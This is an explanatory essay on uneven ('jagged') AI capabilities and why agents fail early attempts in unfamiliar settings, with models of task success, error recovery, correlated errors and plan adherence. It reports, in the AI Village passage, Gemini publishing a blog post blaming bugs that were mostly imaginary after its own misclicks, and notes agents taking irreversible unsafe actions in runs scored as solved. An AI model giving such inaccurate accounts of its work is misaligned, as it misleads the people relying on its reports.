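# Uneven AI capabilities and the failure of first attempts in unfamiliar environments

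## What uneven capabilities and first-contact failures are

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models by having them run small businesses, assigned an AI agent named Luna to open a shop. According to SFist (2026), Luna chose the stock, designed a logo and hired two employees, but failed to schedule anyone for one day of the opening weekend. It then messaged the employees and got one to come in at the last minute.

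An agent here is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a phone line or a bank card. Researchers call a system's capabilities uneven, or jagged, when it is very strong at some things and weak at others that people would expect to go with them. The definition depends on that expectation because no system is equally good at everything, and nobody is puzzled that a chess program cannot drive. People are puzzled when they infer one ability from another, as they safely could with a person, and turn out to be wrong. For example, a person who can recruit shop staff can normally fill in a rota, so an observer may wrongly assume the same of an agent.

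Does such a profile make an agent's first attempts in unfamiliar surroundings likely to fail, and if so, how quickly does failure become rarer with experience? Both questions are easy to get wrong, because several other things can be mistaken for a first-attempt failure or for learning from one.

### Where the idea comes from

As early as 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers had uneven capabilities. High-level reasoning took them relatively little computation, while perception, which people find effortless, took a great deal. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) connect his observation to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do complex language tasks from a handful of examples but could not do simple arithmetic reliably.

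The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with consultants that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues circulated in 2023. Generative AI had then been public for less than a year, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026), and *Organization Science* formally published the study only in March 2026. The models it tested are long out of date, but its central image has held up better. In that image, the boundary of what AI can do weaves back and forth across a line of tasks that seem about equally hard to a person, so AI can do some of them and not others. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that how hard a task seemed to people did not indicate which side of the boundary it fell on.

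Ethan Mollick, one of the co-authors, later wrote about "Jagged AGI" in April 2025 (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with roughly the breadth of human ability). The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that the best models of that spring were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable in others that it often took human expertise to find out where they worked at all.

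Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who did much to popularise the phrase "jagged intelligence", offers a cause. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) describes a language model as both a "genius polymath" and a confused "grade schooler". In the part of the essay that Willison (2025) excerpts, he describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a training method in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to mathematics or coding puzzles, and rewards the correct ones. The model's ability then rises sharply on tasks that a program can check and on similar tasks. Karpathy adds that he has lost trust in benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, because almost all of them are designed to be checkable, so laboratories can train towards them. A high benchmark score may therefore reflect a narrow strength and be weak evidence of related abilities.

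People disagree about whether the unevenness will last. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues that it may well. She gives four reasons. Some work is hard to verify. A business strategy, for example, may take years to prove itself, so it offers no quick reward to train on. Some work depends on context that can't be pasted into a model's input because, unlike a code base, it isn't written down, such as the informal procedures of a finance office. Some settings include people who want the system to go wrong. And much work that looks purely mental has a physical side, as when an event planner walks through a venue. Toner grants that AI may eventually outperform people at most or all things, but her claim is about the order in which abilities arrive and how quickly.

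People on the other side expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its own weak spots. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to endure, but they allow for this possibility. Neither side has much measurement to support its view because, as Morris and colleagues note, nobody yet measures jaggedness routinely.

### How a profile could be measured

Their proposal starts with a list of abilities. It could hold the ten or twenty broad categories of cognitive psychology, which are easy to survey but may not predict performance on real work. It could hold practical skills, which lie closer to jobs but run to about 14,000 in one European catalogue. A third option is to go by what people actually use the models for, which changes from year to year. Whatever the list, the next step compares the model's score on each task with the scores of a human population:

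$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores. The cap $C$, for instance 3, keeps one vastly superhuman result from swamping the rest. The row of $z'$ values is the profile. Its spread gives a single number, the jaggedness index:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}$$

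An index of zero means that the model is better than people, or worse, by the same amount on every task, so a uniformly poor model counts as perfectly smooth. Morris and colleagues calculate the index for two Google models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics ($z'$) | Visual puzzles ($z'$) | Mean | Index $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
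| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored near the top 3% of human competitors in mathematics and near the bottom 16% of people on the puzzles. Its successor improved at both, but more at the puzzles, so its profile is smoother. With only two tasks, the index is just half the difference between the two scores, so the example illustrates the method but does not establish much about either model. The index also depends a good deal on the comparison group. The mathematics column compares the models with experts, but the puzzle column does not. Against ordinary adults, the older model's mathematics score would very probably reach the cap of 3, raising its index from 1.50 to about 2.0.

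That dependence is deliberate. Karpathy and Morris and colleagues both point out that people's abilities are uneven too, but under this definition a model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth. Jaggedness therefore measures how much a model's profile differs from the human one, and so how badly expectations based on human abilities will serve someone who relies on the model.

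The formula has two limits when applied to first attempts. It describes a model on its own, but an agent works inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of action and observation. A calculator in the harness can make up for weak arithmetic, and a clumsy interface can create a weakness the model doesn't have on its own. Morris and colleagues therefore separate the model layer from the system layer, and the whole system makes the first attempt. The index also doesn't show which ability is weak. When a task succeeds only if every required part succeeds, one weak ability can make it fail however high the average is, so the profile explains a particular failure better than the index does.

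### New environments, friction and first contact

A novel environment is a setting whose rules, tools or practical obstacles the agent has not encountered in training or in use. Novelty depends on the agent and the task, so an online shop's control panel may be familiar to one model and new to another. Outsiders also find it hard to establish whether an environment is novel, because few people know what a model's training data contained.

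Much of what is new in a real setting is friction, meaning practical obstacles that a plan leaves out, such as a permit, a read-only folder, a late delivery or a worker nobody scheduled. Toner's best example is a colleague who manages research grants. Her job requires no great intellectual feats, but she has to know several awkward web portals, notice which guidance documents are out of date, and work out who can approve an exception and whether that person prefers email or a call. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, made the same point about AI agents, telling a conference audience that AI performs better when the operation is simpler (Fortune, 2026). AI does best with vending machines. Nobody has found a software interface for the coffee maker, and running a shop and a café also involves contractors, baristas and city regulators.

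A first-contact failure happens when an early attempt at a task in a novel environment fails for a reason that contact with the environment would have revealed, even though the task can be done there. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays the example of an agent that, in its first week of ordering stock, bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. The order fits the definition if nobody had told the agent what equipment the kitchen had, because looking at the kitchen or asking the staff would have revealed that there was no stove.

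The definition excludes mistakes that an agent would also make in a setting it knows well, because those show only that the agent is unreliable. Luna's trouble drawing its own smiley-face logo the same way twice seems to be a mistake of this kind, since being on a new street in San Francisco doesn't make a logo harder to copy.

The requirement that the task be possible rules out cases in which no agent could have succeeded. Applying it correctly depends on defining the task at the right level. The assignment was to stock the café sensibly, which was feasible even though nobody could fry an egg in that kitchen.

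Defeat by an opponent is a separate kind of failure. About 25 journalists at Fortune immediately tried to break a purchasing agent that Andon Labs had lent them. An agent that learns a kitchen has no stove can keep relying on that fact, but a hostile customer who fails with one trick can think of another, so what the agent learned from the last attack may be useless against the next. These failures can be just as serious, but their rate depends as much on the opponent's effort as on how well the agent understands its surroundings.

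### Three ways in which failure becomes rarer

In agent testing, an episode is one complete attempt at a task or game, after which the agent may start again with whatever it has retained. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single try. If an agent's pass@1 rises over several months, its users benefit, but the increase alone isn't enough to tell what changed.

An agent may correct itself within an attempt, as Luna did when it found a worker at short notice. This works only if the environment gives clear evidence of the error, the agent interprets that evidence correctly, and the damage is still reversible. The café agent had clear evidence but misinterpreted it. When it learned that the staff could not cook the eggs, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Even when a correction rescues the current attempt,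 the next one can be just as likely to go wrong.

With memory across attempts, the model stays the same, but the harness keeps notes, records or earlier transcripts that the agent can consult. The agent must also find the stored lesson at the right moment. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff but months later had lost track of it, until Andon Labs told it to look the policy up.

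The remaining route is a newer or retrained model. The jump on the visual puzzles from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is an example. It came from the developer's work on a successor, so it is not evidence that an agent learns from its own failures. Someone who puts an agent to work today can benefit from correction and memory within hours or weeks, but must wait for the developer to supply a better model, which may not be better at the thing that went wrong.

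Human help can look like all three. The founders of Andon Labs signed the shop's lease themselves and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with. When people remove an obstacle, later attempts succeed more often even though the agent is no more capable.

### What would show that unevenness is to blame

A failed first attempt is weak evidence of uneven capabilities, because novices of every kind fail at first. A capable human manager in a new city can overlook a permit or misjudge the stock, and an agent that is mediocre at everything would fail in an unfamiliar shop. Unevenness explains the failure only if a weak ability caused it while the strong ones worked.

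In principle, one could test whether uneven capabilities contribute to first-contact failures by sorting the steps of a task by the ability they need, then running the same agent in a familiar setting and a new one. If newness alone causes the failures, they should rise on all steps, including those that use the agent's strong abilities. If the agent is merely unreliable, the steps that use its weak abilities should fail about as often in the familiar setting as in the new one. A rise mainly on those weak steps would suggest that uneven capabilities play a part. A new environment can produce this pattern by making a weak ability weaker or by requiring it more often, perhaps because the people who built the familiar setting had arranged it so that the agent never needed that ability.

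The weakness must also be measured independently of the failure. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because whichever step failed gets labeled the weak ability, and every failure then confirms the theory.

One of Toner's cases shows how hard the test is to meet. In AI Village, a public project that gives AI models a computer and a shared goal, Google's Gemini set out to sell merchandise. It sold some, then wrote a blog post complaining of technical bugs, including a publish button that did not respond. An editor's note explained that all but one of the bugs were imaginary. Gemini had been misclicking without realising it. Gemini could write and sell but was bad at using a mouse pointer, which is good evidence of an uneven profile. The case is much weaker evidence of a first-contact failure, because a model that cannot click accurately will presumably struggle on familiar websites too.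 It also suggests that a weak ability can block the first route to improvement, since an agent that blames the website has no reason to change how it clicks.

Luna's missing shift raises the same doubt. Luna found and hired its staff but could not keep their schedule straight, and the rest of its work was too patchy to fit the uneven pattern as neatly as that contrast suggests. Two weeks after the opening, The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) described a seemingly random stock with far too many candles, and toilet seat covers that Luna had ordered for the staff bathroom and then listed as merchandise. More scheduling mistakes had also just closed the shop for three days, too long after the opening to count as a first-contact failure. Willison remarks that such experiments often yield amusing anecdotes, and an agent that does something clever and then something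 absurd makes a better anecdote than one that is dull throughout. People will therefore retell cases that seem to show unevenness more often than other cases, which is a reason to give more weight to experiments that count every attempt.

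## How one weak ability can make a whole attempt fail

A weak ability does most damage in a conjunctive task, one that succeeds only if every required part succeeds. Opening a shop comes close, because good stock and a good logo earn nothing on a day when nobody unlocks the door. If the parts succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that the whole attempt works is the product of their separate chances:

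$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) models output as depending on the product of workers' skills. The theory is named after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned at the launch temperature. In the model, two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. The gain from improving any one worker is proportional to the product of everyone else's skill, so a weak worker reduces output most where all the others are good. Firms with good staff therefore bid most for good staff, and workers of similar skill end up together. An AI model's abilities come as a bundle, so this kind of sorting cannot even them out, although a harness can sometimes supply a missing ability.

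### Two imaginary agents

Suppose a task needs five abilities. An even agent succeeds with each of them 80% of the time. An uneven agent succeeds 95% of the time with four of them and 20% of the time with the fifth. Both average 0.8, but the even agent completes the task with probability $0.8^5 = 0.33$ and the uneven one with probability $0.95^4 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means guarantees a result of this kind for any set of numbers:

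$$p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n \le \left(\frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_n}{n}\right)^n$$

The two sides are equal only when all the chances are equal. So for a given average, an even profile does best, provided that the task requires every ability and nothing can substitute for any of them. If either condition fails, an uneven profile can do better.

| Setting (invented figures) | Even agent | Uneven agent |
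|---|---|---|
| Task needs all five abilities | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Task never calls on the fifth ability | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Task needs all five, but a workaround rescues 70% of failures on the fifth | 0.39 | 0.62 |

In the last row, the uneven agent's chance on the fifth part rises from 0.2 to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.76$, perhaps because it can ask an employee. The even agent has the same workaround but fewer failures to fix. A workaround that fixed 29% of failures would be enough to make the two agents equally likely to succeed.

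Someone who sends an agent into a new environment may not know whether the fifth ability will matter there. On these figures, and with no workaround, the uneven agent is more likely to succeed if the probability that the fifth ability matters is below about 71%. Other figures would give a different threshold, but choosing an agent for its strengths may be sensible, even if some of its failures look absurd.

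In practice, abilities may not fail independently. A badly labelled menu, for example, can make an agent fail at both reading and clicking. When failures fall on the same attempts, multiplying the success rates underestimates how often the agent succeeds. The even agent would succeed 80% of the time if its failures overlapped completely, but the uneven agent could never succeed more than 20% of the time, because every success requires its weakest ability to work. Unlike the figure of 0.16, this limit doesn't depend on the failures being independent.

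### Longer tasks

The same arithmetic applies to length. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and any error is fatal, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calculate that at 99% accuracy per step the chance falls below one half at 69 steps. Solving for the number of steps gives the horizon, the longest task that an agent completes at a chosen success rate $s$:

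$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and uses it to show that small gains in accuracy can let an agent complete much longer tasks. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, yet it lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. The derivation assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself, but in the paper's own experiments accuracy fell as a task went on.

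Mild weaknesses also do more harm in longer tasks. An agent that gets each ordinary step right 99.5% of the time would complete fifty of them with probability 0.78. If five of the fifty used a weaker ability that works 90% of the time, the probability would drop to 0.47, even though few people would call that ability a blind spot. Each of those five steps lowers the chance of success about as much as 21 ordinary ones.

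Outside artificial tests nobody can easily count steps, so researchers often use time instead. METR, a research organisation, compares how often AI agents complete a task with how long people need for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results fit a constant hazard. The hazard is the chance that an agent which has not yet failed will fail in the next minute, counted in the minutes a person would need. If it never changes, success declines like radioactivity:

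$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here $T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life, the length of task that it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model also predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times $T_{50}$. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model METR had measured, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those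 that took twelve hours, where a constant hazard would predict about 6%.

### Is the hazard constant?

Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose shape parameter $k$ is 1 for a constant hazard, less than 1 for a falling one and more than 1 for a rising one. The estimates of $k$ clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people. A falling hazard would make agents better at very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse at short tasks that demand high reliability. It is unclear how much worse, because the Weibull curve gives a horizon for 99% success that is one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's own type of curve, and both curves fit the data about equally well.

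The reanalysis has a problem that Ord had raised in a footnote to his original paper. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can look like tasks with a falling hazard. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and 200 minutes on the rest. At 40 minutes it succeeds 56% of the time. If the hazard were constant across all tasks, its success rate at 80 minutes would be the square of that, 31%. The mixture gives 41%, although the hazard never falls within any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR and the reanalysis fitted cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precise the measurements.

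Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a comparable task twice as long. If the hazard rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model. In the older of two data releases, the five strongest models appeared to have a rising hazard. Most of the strong models in the newer release did too, but none did when Zhao separately analyzed the tasks for which METR had timed people and those for which it had estimated the time. The test assumes that runs are independent and that difficulty does not change with length. Even a clear result could mean only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Checking this would require running the same task at several lengths. Until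 then, the half-life is useful for rough estimates at moderate success rates, but not for promising 99% reliability. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

### Errors that the agent repairs

A step model can include recovery with one more parameter. If an agent catches and repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do harm, its effective error rate per step falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$, and its chance of completing $n$ steps becomes

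$$P_n = \left[1-(1-p)(1-r)\right]^n$$

For an imaginary agent that gets 98% of its steps right, recovery changes the outcome a great deal:

| Share of errors repaired | Effective error rate per step | Success over 50 steps | 50% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0.36 | 34 |
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.45 | 43 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.61 | 69 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.90 | 346 |

Repairing half of all errors helps exactly as much as making half as many. Measured repair rates are well below half. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps in two tests of multi-turn tool use, and fully repaired 14% of the runs that contained an error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs of larger models in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the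 agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. That figure counts runs rather than errors, so it is only a rough guide to $r$.

Recovery also depends on where the agent is working. The software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied overlooked 76% of their mistakes in their own reasoning, yet solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. Differences in task difficulty may explain part of this gap. Still, an agent's recovery rate on code is an unreliable guide to its recovery rate in a shop, where no error message appears when a rota has a gap. Fixing a mistake may also require the weak ability that caused it. The Gemini agent that misclicked on a publish button would have needed to click accurately to correct the error.

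The recovery formula still treats errors as independent, but in these runs they clustered. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of this clustering presumably arises because hard tasks contain many wrong steps, not because one error causes another. Either way, it makes average accuracy misleading. If those two rates held throughout a run, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run, and assuming independence would give a 9% chance of completing 50 steps without an error. The chance for an agent that started well would actually be 22%, because the errors would be concentrated in fewer runs, which would be much harder to rescue.

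### Why another attempt may not help

If attempts are independent, $m$ of them produce at least one success with probability $1-(1-P)^m$. The uneven agent from the five-ability example succeeds 16% of the time, so four independent attempts would give it a 51% chance of at least one success. But its 20% success rate on the fifth ability could mean two different things. The agent might get lucky on one attempt in five in any environment, or its approach might suit one environment in five and never work in the others. In the second case, four attempts give it just under a 20% chance of at least one success, and a hundred more would add almost nothing. The first attempt is equally likely to fail in both cases, so the failure rate on first attempts isn't enough to predict how soon a retry will succeed.

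METR's data suggest that agents are often in the worse position. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed at the task. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

Running copies in parallel has the same limitation. An agent can draw up several plans before it acts and choose the most common one, and this works well when the copies go wrong in different ways. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points from voting on school mathematics problems. When errors are correlated, though, $N$ copies are worth fewer independent votes:

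$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two copies. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of a correlation of 0.3, at which eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of attempts could count as more than 3.3. The correlation can be much higher. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors correlated at about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. At 0.91, an unlimited number of copies would count as about 1.1 independent ones.

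One weak ability can also make planning fail. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested models that generated many candidate workflows and chose one by voting. On tasks where a wrong workflow won, Qwen3.5-9B with one sampling method chose the same wrong workflow in 24 of 25 cases on an independent run. With GPT-4o-mini and a changed sampling method, the earlier wrong workflow won again in only 5 of 22 cases. Changing how a model generates plans can therefore help when generating more plans the same way does not.

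Combining models does not reliably make up for one model's weakness, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A buyer who picks the strongest few models, even from different developers, may therefore get models that share many of the same weaknesses.

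### Steps that cannot be undone

An error leaves time for repair only if its damage is slow or reversible. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model. At each step, a run with no error has a 3% chance of picking one up. An existing error then has a 5% chance per step of causing permanent failure, unless the agent repairs it first. Without repair, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. With a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% do. If the environment is harsher, so that the chance of permanent failure is also 25% per step, survival falls to about 24% even though the agent's abilities are unchanged.

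The order of the steps also matters. Kremer considers production in stages, as when Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he painted the face and hands. A mistake at a late stage destroys more valuable work, so the best workers should take the late stages. An agent can't save its strongest abilities for last if the environment requires its weak one at the end, after it has signed the contract and paid for the stock.

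Software can sometimes make steps reversible. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a tool that returns an agent to an earlier state of its work, and reports higher success on long tasks. Going back helps only if the agent then does something different. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The model judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 runs, and that in 56 the restored agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

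Actions in the outside world are harder to undo, and repeating them can make matters worse. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that retried after losing a confirmation message duplicated the original action in 53% of trials, which in a shop could mean paying a supplier twice. Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible. Some occurred in runs that the tests had scored as solved, so a successful result doesn't prove that nothing went wrong along the way.

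### When unevenness predicts a failed first attempt

Uneven capabilities make a failed first attempt likely when the environment requires the weak ability, nothing can substitute for it, and the weakness becomes apparent only after the agent has committed to a course of action. Luna's empty shift met only some of these conditions, because an employee could still fill it at short notice. A missing permit would have been harder to work around, but the founders of Andon Labs compensated for the weak ability in that case. The 120 eggs came closest to meeting all three conditions, because the mistake became apparent only after the order, but a café can still sell coffee after losing a batch of eggs.

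An observer can use a capability profile to identify an agent's weak ability, but whether the agent will need that ability, can work around the weakness or will get a warning in time depends on the environment. In a novel environment, the agent doesn't know these things yet. An observer who knows the environment better can still use the profile to make a forecast. For example, a shopkeeper who had heard that Luna was poor at scheduling could have checked the rota before the opening weekend.

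## Planning a task and carrying it out

"Strong planner, weak executor" seems to describe Luna well, since the agent worked out what a shop needs but then left a gap in the rota. Sinha and colleagues explain the two terms using the example of an agent that books flights. Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order, such as checking each flight's times and baggage allowance, applying discounts and then comparing prices. Execution means carrying out those steps correctly. The description fits some models on long, repetitive work but fits others badly, and some researchers think planning is the weaker skill.

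### Execution when the plan is supplied

In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, eventually fail as puzzles get longer. They concluded that these models give only an illusion of thinking. Sinha and colleagues objected that the models had followed the correct procedure for many steps before going wrong, so they evidently had the right plan but made a mistake while carrying it out.

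Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. The model is given the plan (the words) and all the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so apart from a few badly formatted answers, any mistake is an execution error.

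The first models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. That is an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn, so its accuracy fell as the task went on.

The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add pairs of numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look up each number. So they were weak at keeping track of a changing value while doing something else, which testing each skill separately would not have revealed.

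### The effect of earlier mistakes

A model might get worse during a conversation because the conversation has grown long or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by rewriting the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy on later turns was lower than on the first even when the history contained no errors, so length alone caused some of the decline. This drop was smaller in larger models and almost absent in those with more than 200 billion parameters. Adding errors to the history reduced accuracy further, and using a larger model did not lessen this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a page of wrong sums is most likely to be followed by another wrong sum.

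The errors of the software agents described earlier may have clustered because some tasks were harder than others. But every turn in the dictionary task is equally hard, so the earlier mistakes there must have caused the later ones.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were about as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting old turns helped models that did not reason, but an agent that needs to remember what a supplier agreed to last week can't delete the conversation. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well, because the checking was a long task in which they made more mistakes.

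Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models in this test could not manage more than six. The reasoning models did far better:

| Model | Additions in one turn | Implied rate of uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
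| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. On that assumption, GPT-5 made about one-eighteenth as many errors per step as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The label "weak executor" therefore fitted some of the leading models of September 2025 much better than others.

A very short program in the harness could do this task perfectly, but the agent would still have to call it correctly each time.

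Evidence from more realistic tasks is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-only simulated home). But the categories they counted included plans that were too long or illogical because of earlier errors, so outside the dictionary task it can be hard to tell a failure of execution from a failure of planning.

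### Agents that depart from their own plans

Agents usually have to write their own plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, examined whether they then follow them. They distinguish four planning modes:

- **Predefined:** the agent writes a complete plan and never changes it.
- **Sequential:** the agent takes one step, looks at the result and revises the rest of the plan if necessary.
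- **Hierarchical:** the agent divides the goal into subgoals, hands them to separate workers and combines the results.
- **Search:** the agent writes several rival plans and carries out each one from a fresh start. An AI judge then picks the most promising result without being told which attempts succeeded.

Oota and colleagues ran three fairly small models from 2026 on ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified (500 real problems in open-source software) and two web-browsing tests, Mind2Web and WebArena. In the baseline condition, the agent worked without an explicit plan in a ReAct loop, in which a model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. In another condition, the agent chose a mode and wrote a plan, but the plan was only text in the prompt of the same loop. In the last condition, a program passed the task to an executor, software that makes the agent work in the chosen mode.

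When the plan was only text in the prompt, agents usually departed from it. An automatic checker counted a plan as followed if the agent took all of its checkable steps in order, even with other actions in between. By that standard, the models followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, and in 42% to 68% on WebArena. They followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

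These percentages are rough, because two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed only 71% of the time, and the checker agreed with each of them about as often. Departing from a plan is also not always a mistake. An agent that planned to search three cupboards for a mug should change its plan if it finds the mug in the first.

The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which produced the paper's headline gains, show how much the executors helped:

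| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop, no plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| ReAct loop, plan in the prompt | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Predefined executor | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Sequential executor | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Hierarchical executor | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Search executor | 91.8% | 40.0% |
| Executor for the mode the model chose | 72.1% | 41.5% |

Compared with putting a plan in the prompt, using the best executor for each benchmark raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench. But someone sending an agent into a new environment would not know in advance which executor that was. The gain was smaller when the model chose the executor itself, and Oota and colleagues found no reliable evidence that any of the models matched modes to tasks better than chance. Letting DeepSeek reason before it chose lowered its ALFWorld success to 65.6%.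 Adding eight worked examples raised it to 81.2%, but the examples came from other ALFWorld tasks, so they gave the model some experience of the environment.

The 91.8% for search also includes successes after the first attempt. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek tried an average of 3.3 plans per task, each in a freshly reset home. The extra tries don't explain the whole gain, because search still beat three independent ReAct runs with the same judge by 12 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. But a real café can't be reset after a bad order, so the hierarchical executor's 84.0%, which came from one attempt per task, is the better guide.

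Following plans more faithfully probably doesn't explain these gains either. The most direct test is the predefined executor, which makes the agent follow its original list of steps. With it, DeepSeek gained 8 points on ALFWorld and 1 on SWE-bench, but lost 10 on WebArena. Gemma-4-26B, the weakest of the three models on ALFWorld, rose from 15% to 52% there. The comparison is imperfect because the plans in the ReAct prompts could be of any mode. Still, DeepSeek gained more from dividing up the goal or trying several plans, both of which change the planning as well as the execution.

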